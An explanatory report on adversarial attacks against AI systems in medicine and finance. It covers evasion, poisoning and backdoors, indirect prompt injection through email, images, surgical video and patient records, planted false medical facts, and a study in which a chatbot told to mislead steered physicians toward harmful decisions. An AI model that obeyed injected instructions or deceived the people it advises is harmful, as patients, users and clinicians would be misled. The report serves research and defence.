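# Adversarial attacks on AI in medicine, finance and the military: harms, costs and responsibility

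## What is an adversarial attack, and who is affected when one succeeds?

An adversarial attack is a deliberate manipulation of what an AI system receives or learns from, intended to produce a wrong or harmful output. The target might be a program that reads X-rays, scores loan applications, matches faces or sorts email. Instead of following hand-written rules, such a program uses a model whose parameters, the numbers inside it, are adjusted during training until its outputs fit a large set of examples. Adversarial attacks exploit what the model learned from that training. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) sets out a taxonomy of these attacks for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), so that security specialists and machine-learning researchers can use the same terms.

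Research on adversarial attacks predates the current generation of AI. In 2004 researchers showed that a sender could get past the simple statistical spam filters of the day, and in 2013 two groups independently found an effective general method for fooling neural networks, the layered models behind most modern AI. Vassilev and colleagues counted more than 11,000 papers on the topic from 2021 to July 2024.

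### Evasion, poisoning and prompt injection

In an evasion attack, someone alters the input to a trained model so that it gives the wrong output. This can be done without mathematics. The American company ID.me runs a face-recognition check that several state agencies used to verify people claiming unemployment benefit. In the second half of 2020, the company found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks by people who wore masks, used deepfakes (synthetic images or video of a face) or presented pictures of somebody else. In a later case, federal prosecutors said a New Jersey man wore various wigs and got fake driving licences through the check as part of a US$2.5 million benefit fraud.

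Poisoning happens earlier, when an attacker plants false or tampered data where a model will learn from it or look it up. Google keeps updating Gmail's spam filter on newly received mail, and around 2016 attackers sent it millions of messages, hoping to change what it classified as spam so that their later malicious mail would get through. Crude poisoning makes the whole model worse, and ordinary accuracy tests usually catch it. A backdoor is harder to detect because the model behaves normally until a trigger appears in its input. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (Smith and Ingram, 2025) describes a 2017 experiment in which a model trained on tampered pictures read a stop sign as a speed-limit sign when the stop sign had a yellow square on it.

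Prompt injection is an attack on large language models, the text-predicting systems behind chatbots and AI assistants. Suppose somebody asks an assistant to summarise the day's email, and one message contains a hidden instruction for any AI that reads it to forward the user's correspondence to an outside address. If the assistant complies, it follows a stranger's instructions instead of its user's. This can happen because the model receives its instructions and the material it reads as a single run of text. Vassilev and colleagues call this "indirect" prompt injection, and reserve "direct" for cases where the user types the overriding instructions.

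Model theft, which NIST calls model extraction, means querying a system often enough to build a working copy of its model. Lohn (2020) pointed out in *Hacking AI* that the copy makes every other attack easier.

### The search for a small change

Evasion has a compact mathematical form, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used to put attack and defence into one framework. Write x for an input (say, a photograph), y for its correct label and θ for the model's parameters. A loss function L(θ, x, y) measures how wrong the model is on that input: close to zero for a confident right answer, large for a confident wrong one. The attacker looks for a small change d, of size at most e, that makes the loss as large as possible:

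max over d, with ‖d‖ ≤ e, of L(θ, x + d, y)

The limit e sets how large the attacker's change d can be. For images, researchers often measure the size of d by the largest change to any single pixel. On the common scale of 0 to 255, a limit of 8 means that no pixel's value may change by more than 8, which a viewer would hardly notice. An attacker who can see inside the model can calculate whether slightly raising or lowering each pixel's value would increase the loss, then shift all the pixels a little in the directions that increase it, and repeat.

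Lohn tried this on a photograph of Healy Hall, a building at Georgetown University. A common image classifier labelled the original a castle with 85.8 per cent confidence, a reasonable result because it had no category for universities. The altered photograph looked the same to a person, but the classifier labelled it a triceratops with 99.9 per cent confidence.

Adversarial training wraps a second optimisation around the attacker's. Ordinary training picks the parameters that make the average loss small on the examples as they come. Adversarial training picks the parameters that make the average worst-case loss small:

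min over θ of the average, over all pairs (x, y), of [ max over d, with ‖d‖ ≤ e, of L(θ, x + d, y) ]

In practice the developer attacks the model repeatedly during training and teaches it the correct labels for the altered inputs. If the worst-case loss fell nearly to zero, no permitted change would fool the model. But nobody can find the most damaging change exactly for a large network, because the loss has many separate peaks and a search may stop at one that isn't the highest. Mądry and colleagues restarted their search from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found peaks of very similar height. They therefore conjectured that an attacker using the same kind of information would not do much better. Even so, their best model for small colour photographs classified only 46 per cent of them correctly under strong attack, compared with more than 89 per cent for handwritten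 digits. The method also tends to reduce clean accuracy, meaning accuracy on unaltered inputs.

The second formula gives no guarantee against changes larger than e, or of a kind that e does not measure, such as a wig, which is not a small adjustment to every pixel. Vassilev and colleagues cite a study of a commercial detector of phishing pages (fake websites that collect passwords). The researchers in that study identified 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images, without solving any optimisation problem.

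### What the attacker knows

An attacker needs full knowledge of the model to calculate which way to change each pixel to mislead it. NIST calls an attack with this knowledge a white-box attack, and researchers study such attacks mainly to see how a system performs in the worst case. In a black-box attack, the attacker has little more than an ordinary customer's ability to submit inputs and read the answers.

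An attacker who can only query a model can often still fool it by varying an input and watching how the answers change until the model makes a mistake. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent techniques typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. The attacker can also train a substitute model, attack that and use the result against the real target. Researchers evaded the email protection of the security company Proofpoint with a version of this method. In a grey-box attack, the attacker knows part of how the model works. For example, they might know which facts about a customer a bank's model considers, but not how it weighs them. Keeping a model secret therefore makes an attack harder but does not rule it out.

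### Why a learned flaw resists patching

A conventional software flaw usually sits in particular lines of code, so an engineer can rewrite them and the company can send out an update. A flaw that a model learns in training has no such lines to rewrite, because it arises from the interaction between the training data and the training procedure. It may be spread across millions of parameters that also contribute to correct outputs.

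*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) gives an influential account of where these flaws come from. Training rewards a model for using any pattern that predicts the right label, including faint ones that no person would notice. Some of these patterns are brittle, so a tiny change to the input can make them predict the wrong label.

To test this, the team altered ordinary images slightly so that a standard model misclassified them, then relabelled each image with the model's wrong answer. To a person, the images looked mislabelled, with dogs tagged as cats, but a new model trained on them did well on unaltered pictures. The visible content could not have taught it the right answers, so the faint patterns must carry real information. Models trained separately tend to find the same patterns, which would explain why an attack on a substitute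 often works on the target. Because the patterns are informative, fixing the weakness also means removing evidence the model relies on.

This account does not cover every case. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) trained four more copies of each model from different random starting points and checked whether an attack that succeeded on the original also changed the copies' answers. Attacks that made very small alterations often did not, because they exploited a flaw peculiar to one model. Larger alterations mostly exploited the shared, brittle patterns. When the team built attack images designed not to carry over to other models, routine flipping, cropping and rotation restored the right answer about 86 per cent of the time. Ordinary attack images still fooled the model about 95 per cent of the time after the same treatment.

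These experiments used small benchmark images, and Crawford and colleagues think there is no sharp line between the two kinds of weakness. Still, the results suggest that if a hospital or bank retrained a model on the same data, the accidental blind spots would probably change, while the shared patterns would come back.

Musser, Spring and colleagues (2023) wrote *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* after a workshop of engineers, lawyers and officials. They reported that fixing a flaw in a model may require expensive retraining, may worsen the model's performance on ordinary inputs, and may not be feasible at all. They expected that companies would more often leave systems with known flaws online and try to limit the damage. Some encryption methods have proofs of safety, but Vassilev and colleagues find none for widely used machine-learning algorithms, so buyers cannot ask for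 one.

Prompt injection is hard to patch for a different reason. Older web software suffered from SQL injection, in which an attacker typed database commands into a form field meant for, say, a surname. Programmers learned to prevent this by sending commands and data separately, but language models do not offer that separation. Developers can train a model to give priority to its instructions, or mark which text is only data, but *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argues that these measures add the distinction to a technology that does not inherently make it. According to the news site The Record, the NCSC advises treating prompt injection as a "residual risk" and managing it through careful design and operation, which may mean limiting what people use these systems for.

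### Errors, attacks and break-ins

AI systems also fail when nobody is attacking them. A model may misread a scan because the hospital bought a new scanner, or reject a creditworthy borrower whose income arrives in an unusual pattern. NIST's taxonomy excludes these failures because an attack requires someone who wants the system to fail.

It is hard to tell from an input whether someone intended an attack. Musser and colleagues give the example of a person who wears sunglasses to make face recognition harder, which one observer might call an attack and another might call normal behaviour. They add that many security teams lack the expertise to recognise an attack on a model. Some attacks will therefore be mistaken for ordinary errors, so counts of known attacks are probably too low.

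An attacker can also break into the computers around a model, whereas the man in the wig and the senders of the Gmail messages used the same access as everyone else. Smith and Ingram distinguish attacks on a model's learned behaviour from attacks on the stored data, software and hardware around it, and they judge that an intruder who already has access will often find the second kind more practical. In late 2022, for instance, someone published a malicious software package under the same name as a component of PyTorch, a popular toolkit for building AI. Developers' machines installed it, and it sent usernames and private files to the attacker without causing any model to make an error. The categories can overlap, since a hacker who breaks into a company's servers to tamper with its training data is also carrying out a poisoning attack.

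### The parties

An attack can involve four parties besides the attacker. The developer builds or trains the model or the product that contains it. For systems that generate text or images, several organisations often share this role: one collects data, another trains a general-purpose model, and a third turns that model into an application. A weakness in the general-purpose model can then affect many products whose makers had no part in training it. The deployer is the hospital, lender, insurer or armed force that uses the system.

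An attack can also affect the person the system helps to make a decision about, such as a patient or a loan applicant. This person seldom chose the system and may not know that it exists. Participants in the workshop that Musser and colleagues describe widely agreed that people should generally be told when a model is involved in a high-stakes decision about them. Third parties have no dealings with the system but may still be harmed. For example, taxpayers lose money when a public agency pays a fraudster, and civilians near a military target may be hurt.

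One party can have two of these roles. In the New Jersey fraud, the attacker was also the person whose identity the system was judging. ID.me, the developer, controlled the face check and could have made it harder to fool with a wig. The state agencies, as deployers, could have asked for further proof before paying. Any money the scheme took came from public funds, not from ID.me, so the loss fell on taxpayers, who had no say in how strict the check should be.

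## How can attacks on medical AI harm patients?

An attacker can alter what a medical AI model reads or learns from to make it give a wrong answer. This injures a patient only if the patient or a doctor relies on that answer, and the patient then misses a needed treatment or gets a harmful one. Most experiments measure how often the model's answers are wrong, and a few test whether doctors rely on them. These experiments use stored images, recorded operations and written cases, so they do not measure injuries.

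### Altered scans

In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration announced its first approval of an image-reading algorithm that could make a diagnosis without a clinician. In *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*, Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues (2018) asked what an attacker could do to such systems. They built three classifiers modelled on leading published ones. On unaltered images, the classifiers were right 91.0 per cent of the time for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, 94.9 per cent for a collapsed lung in chest X-rays, and 87.6 per cent for melanoma in close-up photographs of the skin.

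The team then altered the images with the repeated pixel search that Mądry and colleagues had used. When the search had full access to the model, accuracy fell to zero on all three tasks, and the models' average confidence in their wrong answers was 100 per cent. A hospital where people review only low-confidence results would have missed these errors.

The team also tested the attack without access to the original models, using a substitute model instead. Accuracy fell to 0.01 per cent for eye disease, 15.1 per cent for collapsed lungs and 37.9 per cent for melanoma, although the images looked unchanged. The substitute had the same design as the original, which made the attack easier. An attacker could plausibly have matched the design in 2018, when most published medical classifiers started from one of a few standard networks.

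Another attack used a visible patch that could mislead a model when pasted onto any image. Accuracy dropped below 1 per cent when the attacker had access to the model and below 10 per cent without it. Patches cut from ordinary images left accuracy between 67.5 and 92.1 per cent, so the computed pattern reduced accuracy far more than covering part of the image did. Finlayson and colleagues suggested that someone could fix such a patch to the lens of an eye camera, which would alter every photograph as it was taken, without anyone needing access to the hospital's computers.

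A doctor looking at an altered scan might still catch the error, because the disease remains visible. This is less likely in borderline cases, where specialists disagree anyway and the model's mistake would look like a reasonable opinion. Swapping in another person's scan would be riskier for the attacker, because retinal images and X-rays are often as distinctive as fingerprints and software could compare a new image with the patient's earlier ones. A small pixel change is harder to detect this way because it leaves those distinctive features in place. Finlayson and colleagues were mainly concerned with fraudulent insurance claims, but the same technique could make a model classify a melanoma as harmless, which might delay the patient's treatment by months.

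*Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks* (Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska, 2026) describes a way to detect manipulated scans by adding faint random noise to a scan and running the model on it again. The model's answer barely changes for a genuine scan but tends to shift back towards the correct one for a manipulated scan, because the noise disrupts the attacker's finely fitted pattern more than it disrupts the picture. Across three public image collections, three models and four standard attacks, the check caught 94.8 per cent of manipulated scans and wrongly flagged 3.0 per cent of genuine ones.

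That false-alarm rate would be a problem in a busy hospital. If one scan in 10,000 were manipulated, staff would have to investigate more than 300 false alarms for each attack they caught. An attacker who knew about the check could also look for a change that survives the noise.

### Text hidden in an image

An attacker has to calculate how to alter pixels in this way. Vision-language models, which take images and text and reply in text, also read any writing in an image, so an attacker can put a prompt injection there.

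Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, tested prompt injection on images from 18 patients, each showing a confirmed cancer that looked highly suspicious. They included liver scans, photographs of melanomas, views from inside the gut and stained tissue under a microscope. In 594 attacks on four models, the team added an instruction to report that the organ looked healthy. They put it in the text accompanying the image, in the image itself, or in an earlier image in the same conversation.

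OpenAI's GPT-4o missed 22 per cent of the cancers without an attack and 89 per cent with one. For Reka Core, from the company Reka, the miss rate rose from 41 to 92 per cent. It rose from 35 to 70 per cent for Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus and from 17 to 57 per cent for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Even without an attack, these models missed between a sixth and two fifths of cancers that would have been obvious to specialists, so no hospital could safely have relied on them alone in 2024, when the team ran the tests.

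Some of the injected text was tiny, and some was dark grey on black, the usual background of a scan. Faint text worked about as well as clearly visible text on GPT-4o and Reka Core, but much less well on the two Claude models. Clusmann and colleagues describe the hidden text as not obvious to a human observer, but did not test whether clinicians would spot it.

They also tried two defences. One added a reminder to follow the highest ethical standards, and the other asked a second copy of the model to look for malicious content and correct the first answer. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved significantly, and only with the reminder, which cut the share of successful attacks from 64.8 to 27.8 per cent. The second copy probably failed because it read the same image and had the same weakness.

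### A false reading on the surgical screen

Doctors have less time to check an AI model's answer during an operation. In *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support*, Zhang, Qadir and colleagues (2026) tested four models on 100 short clips from keyhole operations and bowel examinations. The team included two researchers from the oncology study. They gave the models eight tasks, such as finding a sponge or needle still inside the patient, spotting polyps (growths that can turn into bowel cancer) and noticing bleeding. For the main attack, they placed a small box in the corner of the video containing a false result, worded like the output of an automatic monitoring program.

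When the box stayed on screen throughout, accuracy across all tasks fell from 80 to 50 per cent for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most resistant of the four models, and from 70 to 16 per cent for Alibaba's Qwen 2.5-VL. Even a box in only the first frame reduced Qwen's accuracy to 39 per cent.

The team examined bleeding more closely because attackers could want either a missed bleed or a false alarm. They took ten clips with visible bleeding and ten without, and ran each three times. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

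| Model | Bleeding, no attack | Bleeding, box denies it | No bleeding, no attack | No bleeding, box reports it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100 | 77 | 90 | 67 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 100 | 57 | 73 | 20 |
| o4-mini-high (OpenAI) | 80 | 50 | 97 | 50 |
| Qwen 2.5-VL | 100 | 42 | 70 | 3 |

The exact percentages are uncertain because there were so few clips, but every model did worse in both directions. Zhang and colleagues describe how a missed bleed could injure a patient. The model reads "no bleeding" in the corner of the image and gives no alert, so the team takes longer to stop the bleeding, and the patient's blood pressure and circulation become unstable. False alarms could also do harm, because a surgeon might interrupt a delicate step to look for a bleed that isn't there, or learn to ignore the alerts.

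How likely this is depends on what the surgeon uses the model for. The surgeon watches the same video, and the researchers chose clips in which the right answer was clear, so an attentive surgeon would probably have seen the blood without help. The danger is greater when staff leave a task to the model. If a hospital used a model to count sponges and needles, staff could leave one inside the patient because of a false "none detected".

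Zhang and colleagues doubt that anyone would notice the manipulation on the screen. When they disguised the false message as an ordinary equipment readout, such as the gas flow used in keyhole surgery, o4-mini-high did as badly as with the plain box. The disguise was less effective on the other three models. The team think that watching the display is not a sufficient safeguard in a busy operating theatre, but they did not test this by showing the clips to surgeons.

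Asking the model to explain its verdict might not help either. In another test, the models had to assess the colour, flow, source and amount of blood before giving a verdict. The false message changed those assessments, especially of flow and amount, as well as the verdict. A surgeon who asked why the model reported no bleeding could therefore get an incorrect description of the scene that matched the incorrect verdict. Under attack, working through these steps made Qwen 2.5-VL more accurate but o4-mini-high less accurate.

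### False notes and invented evidence

Chatbots that give medical advice take in text from patients, records and web pages. In *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*, Lee, Jun and colleagues (2025) simulated 216 conversations between a patient and a chatbot, half of them with an attack, using three small, cheap models: GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and Claude 3 Haiku. In the attacked conversations, a program added hidden instructions to the patient's message asking for treatment. Some instructions tailored a bad recommendation to the patient's circumstances. Others cited fake guidelines or fake reviews of clinical trials.

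The chatbot gave the unsafe recommendation in 102 of the 108 attacked conversations (94.4 per cent), compared with 4 of the 108 without an attack. These recommendations varied widely in how dangerous they were. All 45 attempts to promote red ginseng, a herbal remedy, succeeded, including for patients with cancer or rectal bleeding. So did all nine attempts to get the chatbot to recommend the painkiller meperidine to a patient whose antidepressant makes it dangerous. Attacks also succeeded in 33 of 36 attempts involving unnecessary opioids and 15 of 18 involving harmful treatments in pregnancy. In 75 of the 108 attacked conversations, the chatbot was still giving the bad advice two turns later, after the patient had asked about safety.

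Claude 3 Haiku refused all three times to recommend thalidomide, a drug that causes severe birth defects, to a pregnant woman with nausea. In October 2025 the team tried a refined version of this attack on three much stronger models, five times each. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro recommended the drug every time and Claude 4.5 Sonnet did so four times out of five, though none of them recommended it without an attack.

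Fifteen attempts at one scenario cannot give a reliable success rate. The attacker also had an advantage, because malicious code in the patient's browser changed the message before it left the computer. The model received the attacker's words as if the patient had typed them, whereas an instruction hidden in a document reaches the model as part of something the user asked it to read.

Newer releases have replaced the GPT, Gemini, Claude and Qwen models tested in the oncology, surgical and medical-advice studies, so the attack success rates do not apply directly to a product a hospital would buy today. Gemini 2.5 Pro resisted the surgical attacks better than the older Gemini 1.5 Pro, but the attacks in the thalidomide test still succeeded against some of the strongest models available at the time.

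Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner (2026), in *The Model Knows Better*, tested Qwen3.8-27B and an older model, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, on 591 questions from the US medical licensing examination. The attacker could only add one passage to the patient's record and could not see the system's instructions or answers. The passage changed a correct answer into the specific wrong one the attacker wanted in 28.7 per cent of cases with Qwen and 52.2 per cent with Llama.

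Sakib and colleagues also tested teams of AI agents, in which several copies of a model take on clinical roles and discuss the case. One such team did hardly better than a single model with Qwen, where the attack succeeded in 26.8 per cent of cases, and worse than a single model with Llama, where it succeeded in 60.9 per cent. All the agents read the same altered record, so they tended to make the same mistake and outvote any that disagreed.

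The most troublesome passages read like something a doctor would write and gave the model no instructions, so filters that look for suspicious commands tend to miss them. In one example, a newborn had been exposed to HIV and needed a preventive drug. The system changed its recommendation after a false note claimed that a group of experts had agreed on reassurance instead. Notes of this type succeeded in 31 per cent of cases with Qwen and 44 per cent with Llama, even with the best existing defence against them.

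Text can sway a model without being false or hidden. *AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads* (Shryock, 2026) reports a test of 12 models on 33 cases written by physicians. A clearly labelled advertisement for a drug raised the share of answers that chose it from 35 to 47.6 per cent.

Sakib and colleagues found a defence that helped. When they showed a misled model the false passage separately and asked whether the patient's symptoms and test results supported it, the model rejected it 84 to 89 per cent of the time. They turned this into an automatic check that separates the findings in a record from the opinions, removes any opinion the findings do not support, and has the model decide again. On the examination questions, the attack success rate fell to between 4 and 7 per cent, with almost no loss of accuracy on questions that had not been attacked. The check did less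 well on a different test with free-text answers, where it reduced harmful recommendations from about 27–33 per cent to 12–20 per cent. It also relies on the recorded findings being true, so an attacker who could forge a blood result could give the model false evidence to support a false opinion.

### Poisoned medical knowledge

Poisoning can corrupt a medical model before it is used on patients. According to *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Clinical LLMs Through Data Poisoning Attacks* (2024), medical language models are open to this because their developers train them largely on public text, some of which anyone can write, and because clinical researchers often build on models that others have trained and shared. Among earlier demonstrations, Lee and colleagues cite a 2025 paper in *Nature Medicine* by Alber, Yang and colleagues on the vulnerability of medical language models to data poisoning.

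Tampering with the finished model can have a similar effect. In *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* (2024), Han, Nebelung and colleagues changed 1.1 per cent of a model's internal numbers to make it repeat false medical facts. They tested the method on 1,025 such facts, and the model performed as well as before on other biomedical tasks. The attacker edits the model itself rather than its training data, so this is not strictly poisoning. An attacker would need access to the model file, and could, for example, alter a free model and republish it.

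A hospital that tested the altered model's general medical knowledge would probably find nothing wrong, because the attack changes only the facts the attacker chose. The patient's record would contain nothing suspicious either. The check Sakib and colleagues propose would also be weaker here, because it relies on a model's medical knowledge to decide which opinions are sound. A model that had learned that a dangerous drug was safe in pregnancy might approve a note recommending it.

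### How an attacker gets in

All of these experiments start with the manipulation already in place. Sakib and colleagues say they did not study how false text would enter a record. Zhang and colleagues note that little evidence exists about how common such attacks are or how much damage they do.

Someone who has broken into a hospital's computers may be able to change a drug dose directly in a patient's record, without fooling a model. Attacks that need no break-in are therefore the more distinctive risk of medical AI. Clusmann and colleagues point out that hospitals receive scans from outside clinics, sometimes on unprotected discs, and may send them to an outside company that runs the model. Records include notes copied from other systems, and some AI tools retrieve documents from elsewhere. In each case, an outsider could add to the model's input without a hospital password.

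Hospitals may not know whether their AI systems would withstand an attack. *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (Eniolade, 2026) reports that hospitals deploy clinical models without formal adversarial testing, partly because few clinical teams have the statistical skill, software and time for it. AI agents might make this testing easier. Eniolade gave three agents a written audit procedure for small models that predict breast cancer or death in intensive care, and two of them completed it correctly in all 18 of their attempts. This shows that they can follow a procedure, but a hospital would still need to know that the procedure covers the attacks it is likely to face.

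### Would a doctor notice?

Hospitals usually expect a clinician to check an AI's output before it affects a patient, and Clusmann and colleagues recommend this for critical decisions. *Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence* (Barrit, Salvagno and colleagues, 2026) tested how well this check works when the AI has been instructed to mislead. The study recruited 225 physicians from 42 countries with expertise in neurocritical care, the intensive care of patients with severe brain injury or illness. The physicians made a series of diagnostic and treatment decisions on anonymised cases with help from an AI model. They did not know that the model had been instructed to steer them towards the correct option in one condition and towards a harmful one in the other. Experts had agreed in advance which options were correct and which were harmful.

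The physicians chose the harmful option in 2 per cent of the targeted decisions with the helpful version and 49 per cent with the hostile version, while the rate of correct decisions fell from 83 to 25 per cent. With the hostile version, 190 of the 225 physicians made at least one harmful decision, compared with 21 with the helpful version. More experienced physicians were not clearly better protected. Of the 190 who made a harmful decision, 141 reported nothing unusual about the AI, and only two physicians in the experiment suspected that it was systematically steering them.

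This is strong evidence that expertise alone is not enough, but the attack was severe. The model had standing instructions to mislead and could adapt its arguments to the conversation. An attacker needs more control to do this than to insert one false line in a record. The physicians were also working from case files. On a ward, they could have examined the patient again, and a nurse or pharmacist might have questioned the order.

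Doctors cope better with AI advice that is merely poor. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, gave 228 US critical care physicians imperfect AI advice on difficult cases of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Those who saw a simple recommendation chose the best treatment 56.3 per cent of the time. If they had always followed the advice, they would have done so only 31.8 per cent of the time, so they overrode many of its mistakes.

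The two experiments used different cases and decisions, so they do not show what caused the gap. One plausible explanation is that a fixed recommendation leaves the doctor to do the reasoning, while a chatbot meant to mislead can give reasons and answer objections. It can also select errors that look convincing, which a system that is merely inaccurate produces only by chance.

Physicians trained to use AI can still be misled by its errors. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial of 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. They worked through six fictitious cases and could consult ChatGPT, but for one group the researchers had inserted serious errors into its suggestions. That group scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning, even though only about 70 per cent of participants consulted the chatbot.

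The order in which doctors work may matter more. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that clinicians deferred to an AI more often when they saw its suggestion before forming their own view. A hospital could ask doctors to record a provisional diagnosis first, to compare with the AI's answer. This works only if they have independent information, such as the original scan or a physical examination, because a diagnosis based on an AI summary of a falsified record would rely on the same false information.

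Clinicians also need to feel free to overrule the system. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports research which found that such doctors could be more likely to lose a malpractice suit. A doctor who knows this may hesitate to reject an answer that looks wrong, which would help an attacker.

### When no clinician checks

People who ask a chatbot about their own health are the most directly exposed. The attack that Lee and colleagues simulated uses malicious code in a browser and would not require access to a hospital. The Columbia article reports that experienced primary care physicians resisted AI mistakes much better than laypeople did. Without a physician's knowledge to check an explanation against, a patient may treat the explanation itself as evidence.

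If a chatbot recommended thalidomide to a pregnant woman, she would still need a prescription, so a doctor or pharmacist would have a chance to stop her from taking it. Patients can buy red ginseng without one. Lee and colleagues classed some of their ginseng scenarios as only moderately harmful, yet a person with diabetes or high blood pressure could follow that advice the same day and put off effective treatment. False reassurance could delay treatment just as easily, because the patient only has to do nothing.

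If an algorithm is allowed to read retinal photographs without a clinician, a patient whose manipulated image is read as healthy may go home without seeing a specialist. A positive result usually leads to an appointment where a specialist can find the error, so an attack that hides disease is more likely to go undetected than one that creates a false positive.

AI agents, which can carry out tasks as well as answer questions, may leave more of a hospital's routine work unchecked. *Health care's emerging risk* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes a survey of 250 health security and AI officials for Imprivata, a company that sells digital security. It found that 28 per cent of organisations already used agents regularly and another 44 per cent were testing them. Some 72 per cent of respondents said staff were deploying AI tools or agents without formal approval from the IT department. Imprivata has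 a commercial interest in such findings, but an agent the IT department does not know about is unlikely to have had a security review.

An AI agent with broad access to records could alter a doctor's orders, and experts told Bettelheim that an outsider might take control of such an agent through prompt injection. The patient could then receive the wrong drug without any clinician having seen the AI's reasoning. An attacker could also use this access to expose private information. *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* (2026) gives the example of a request that makes a poorly secured system list every patient with HIV.

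According to Bettelheim, rural hospitals and clinics may be especially vulnerable because they have tight budgets and overworked staff. They may also need AI most because of these shortages, which leave fewer people free to check what it does.

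## What do attacks on lending, fraud-detection and payment systems cost?

Banks and payment companies can measure the cost of a model's mistakes more easily than hospitals can. If a lender's model rates an applicant as safe and the applicant stops paying, the lender knows how much it lost. It is much harder to tell whether someone caused the mistake on purpose. *FraudBench* (Zeng, Bi and colleagues, 2026) cites an industry figure that puts the worldwide cost of card fraud in 2024 at US$33.41 billion. The total covers all card fraud without separating out the cases where people fooled a model. Estimates of what these attacks cost therefore come mostly from experiments and calculations, although a very large theft in October 2026 involved a company's own AI tool.

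### Attacking a table instead of a picture

Most financial models take tables as input. Each row is a loan application or a payment, and each column is a field such as income, amount or card type. Changing a row is harder than changing a photograph, where an attacker can alter any pixel slightly and still have a photograph.

A loan applicant controls only some of the information a lender uses. They can overstate their income, ask for a different amount or give another purpose for the loan, but they cannot edit a credit bureau's record of their past borrowing or the lender's record of how they have used their account.

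The fields also have to agree with each other. For an ordinary loan, the monthly instalment follows from the amount, the monthly interest rate r and the number of months t:

instalment = amount × r(1 + r)^t / ((1 + r)^t − 1)

A $10,000 loan at 1 per cent a month over 36 months has a monthly instalment of $332.14. An attack designed for images might lower the instalment to $325 without changing the other figures, and a simple check would reject the application before the model scored it. The same attack might produce a payment card that is partly Visa and partly Mastercard, because it treats every column as a number to adjust.

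Lenders and card companies give their models risk scores and other measures calculated from data they hold. An attacker filling in an application cannot see these measures or work out how an answer will affect them. Many of these companies also use models built from decision trees, which sort cases through a series of yes-or-no questions. The output of such a model changes in jumps, so an attacker cannot follow a smooth slope and has to experiment with queries or attack a substitute model.

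These obstacles protect the lender, but human review is a weaker safeguard for tables than for images. A doctor can still see the tumour in an altered scan, while a loan officer who sees an income of $52,000 instead of $48,000 has no reason to suspect anything.

### Card fraud that gets through

In *Foe for Fraud*, Fok, Zeng and colleagues (2025) attacked a fraud detector trained on 284,807 card payments that Europeans made over two days in 2013. Only 492 were fraudulent, so a model that approved every payment would be right 99.8 per cent of the time. The useful measure is recall, the share of frauds the model catches.

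The detector was a logistic regression, which computes a weighted sum of the fields and turns it into a probability. It caught 92 per cent of the frauds, although about five out of six of its alarms were false. With full access to the model, the team shifted all the fields at once in the directions that would mislead it, and it then caught only 56 per cent. Accuracy stayed at 99 per cent, so a bank that monitored only accuracy would have missed the change.

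The team then tested 36 of the altered frauds on a random forest, a model that takes a vote among many decision trees. It was trained on the same payments as the first model but worked quite differently, and it also missed 34 of the 36. A bank that added a second model as a backup might therefore get less protection than it expected.

A criminal probably could not carry out this attack. The publishers of the data had blended the original fields into 28 anonymous columns to protect cardholders' privacy. In one example, the attack changed the value in each of these columns by 2.2, reduced the payment from 19.73 to 17.53 and changed its time by 2.2 seconds. A fraudster can choose the amount and the time, but has no way to set a blend of unknown fields to a chosen value.

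The size of the change also mattered. When Zeng and colleagues attacked a neural network trained on the same data but allowed only much smaller changes, none of the model's decisions changed. The drop from 92 to 56 per cent shows that a simple detector can be fragile, but a bank cannot use it to estimate how much more fraud to expect.

### Putting a price on a worse credit model

Baviskar (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness in Financial Machine Learning*, tried to express the damage in money. The study trained a small neural network to predict which borrowers would fail to repay, and gave the attacker full access to it. The attacker could change each field by up to 0.05 standard deviations, a measure of how widely its values vary. Each field had to stay within a plausible range, but the fields did not have to be consistent with each other. Baviskar also outlined how to apply the method to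 fraud detection, but reported results only for credit.

The study used a score called AUROC to measure how well the model ranked borrowers by risk. AUROC is the chance that the model rates a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. Under attack, AUROC fell from 0.735 to 0.658 and accuracy from 81.3 to 74.3 per cent.

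To turn this into money, Baviskar used the standard formula for expected loss on a loan:

expected loss = probability of default × share lost if the borrower defaults × amount owed

Total expected loss across all the loans rose by about 5 per cent, from 15,070.90 to 15,841.35 notional units. Two measures of unusually bad outcomes rose less. Value at risk, the loss that the lender should exceed only 5 per cent of the time, rose by 2 per cent, and expected shortfall, the average loss in those worst cases, rose by 0.7 per cent.

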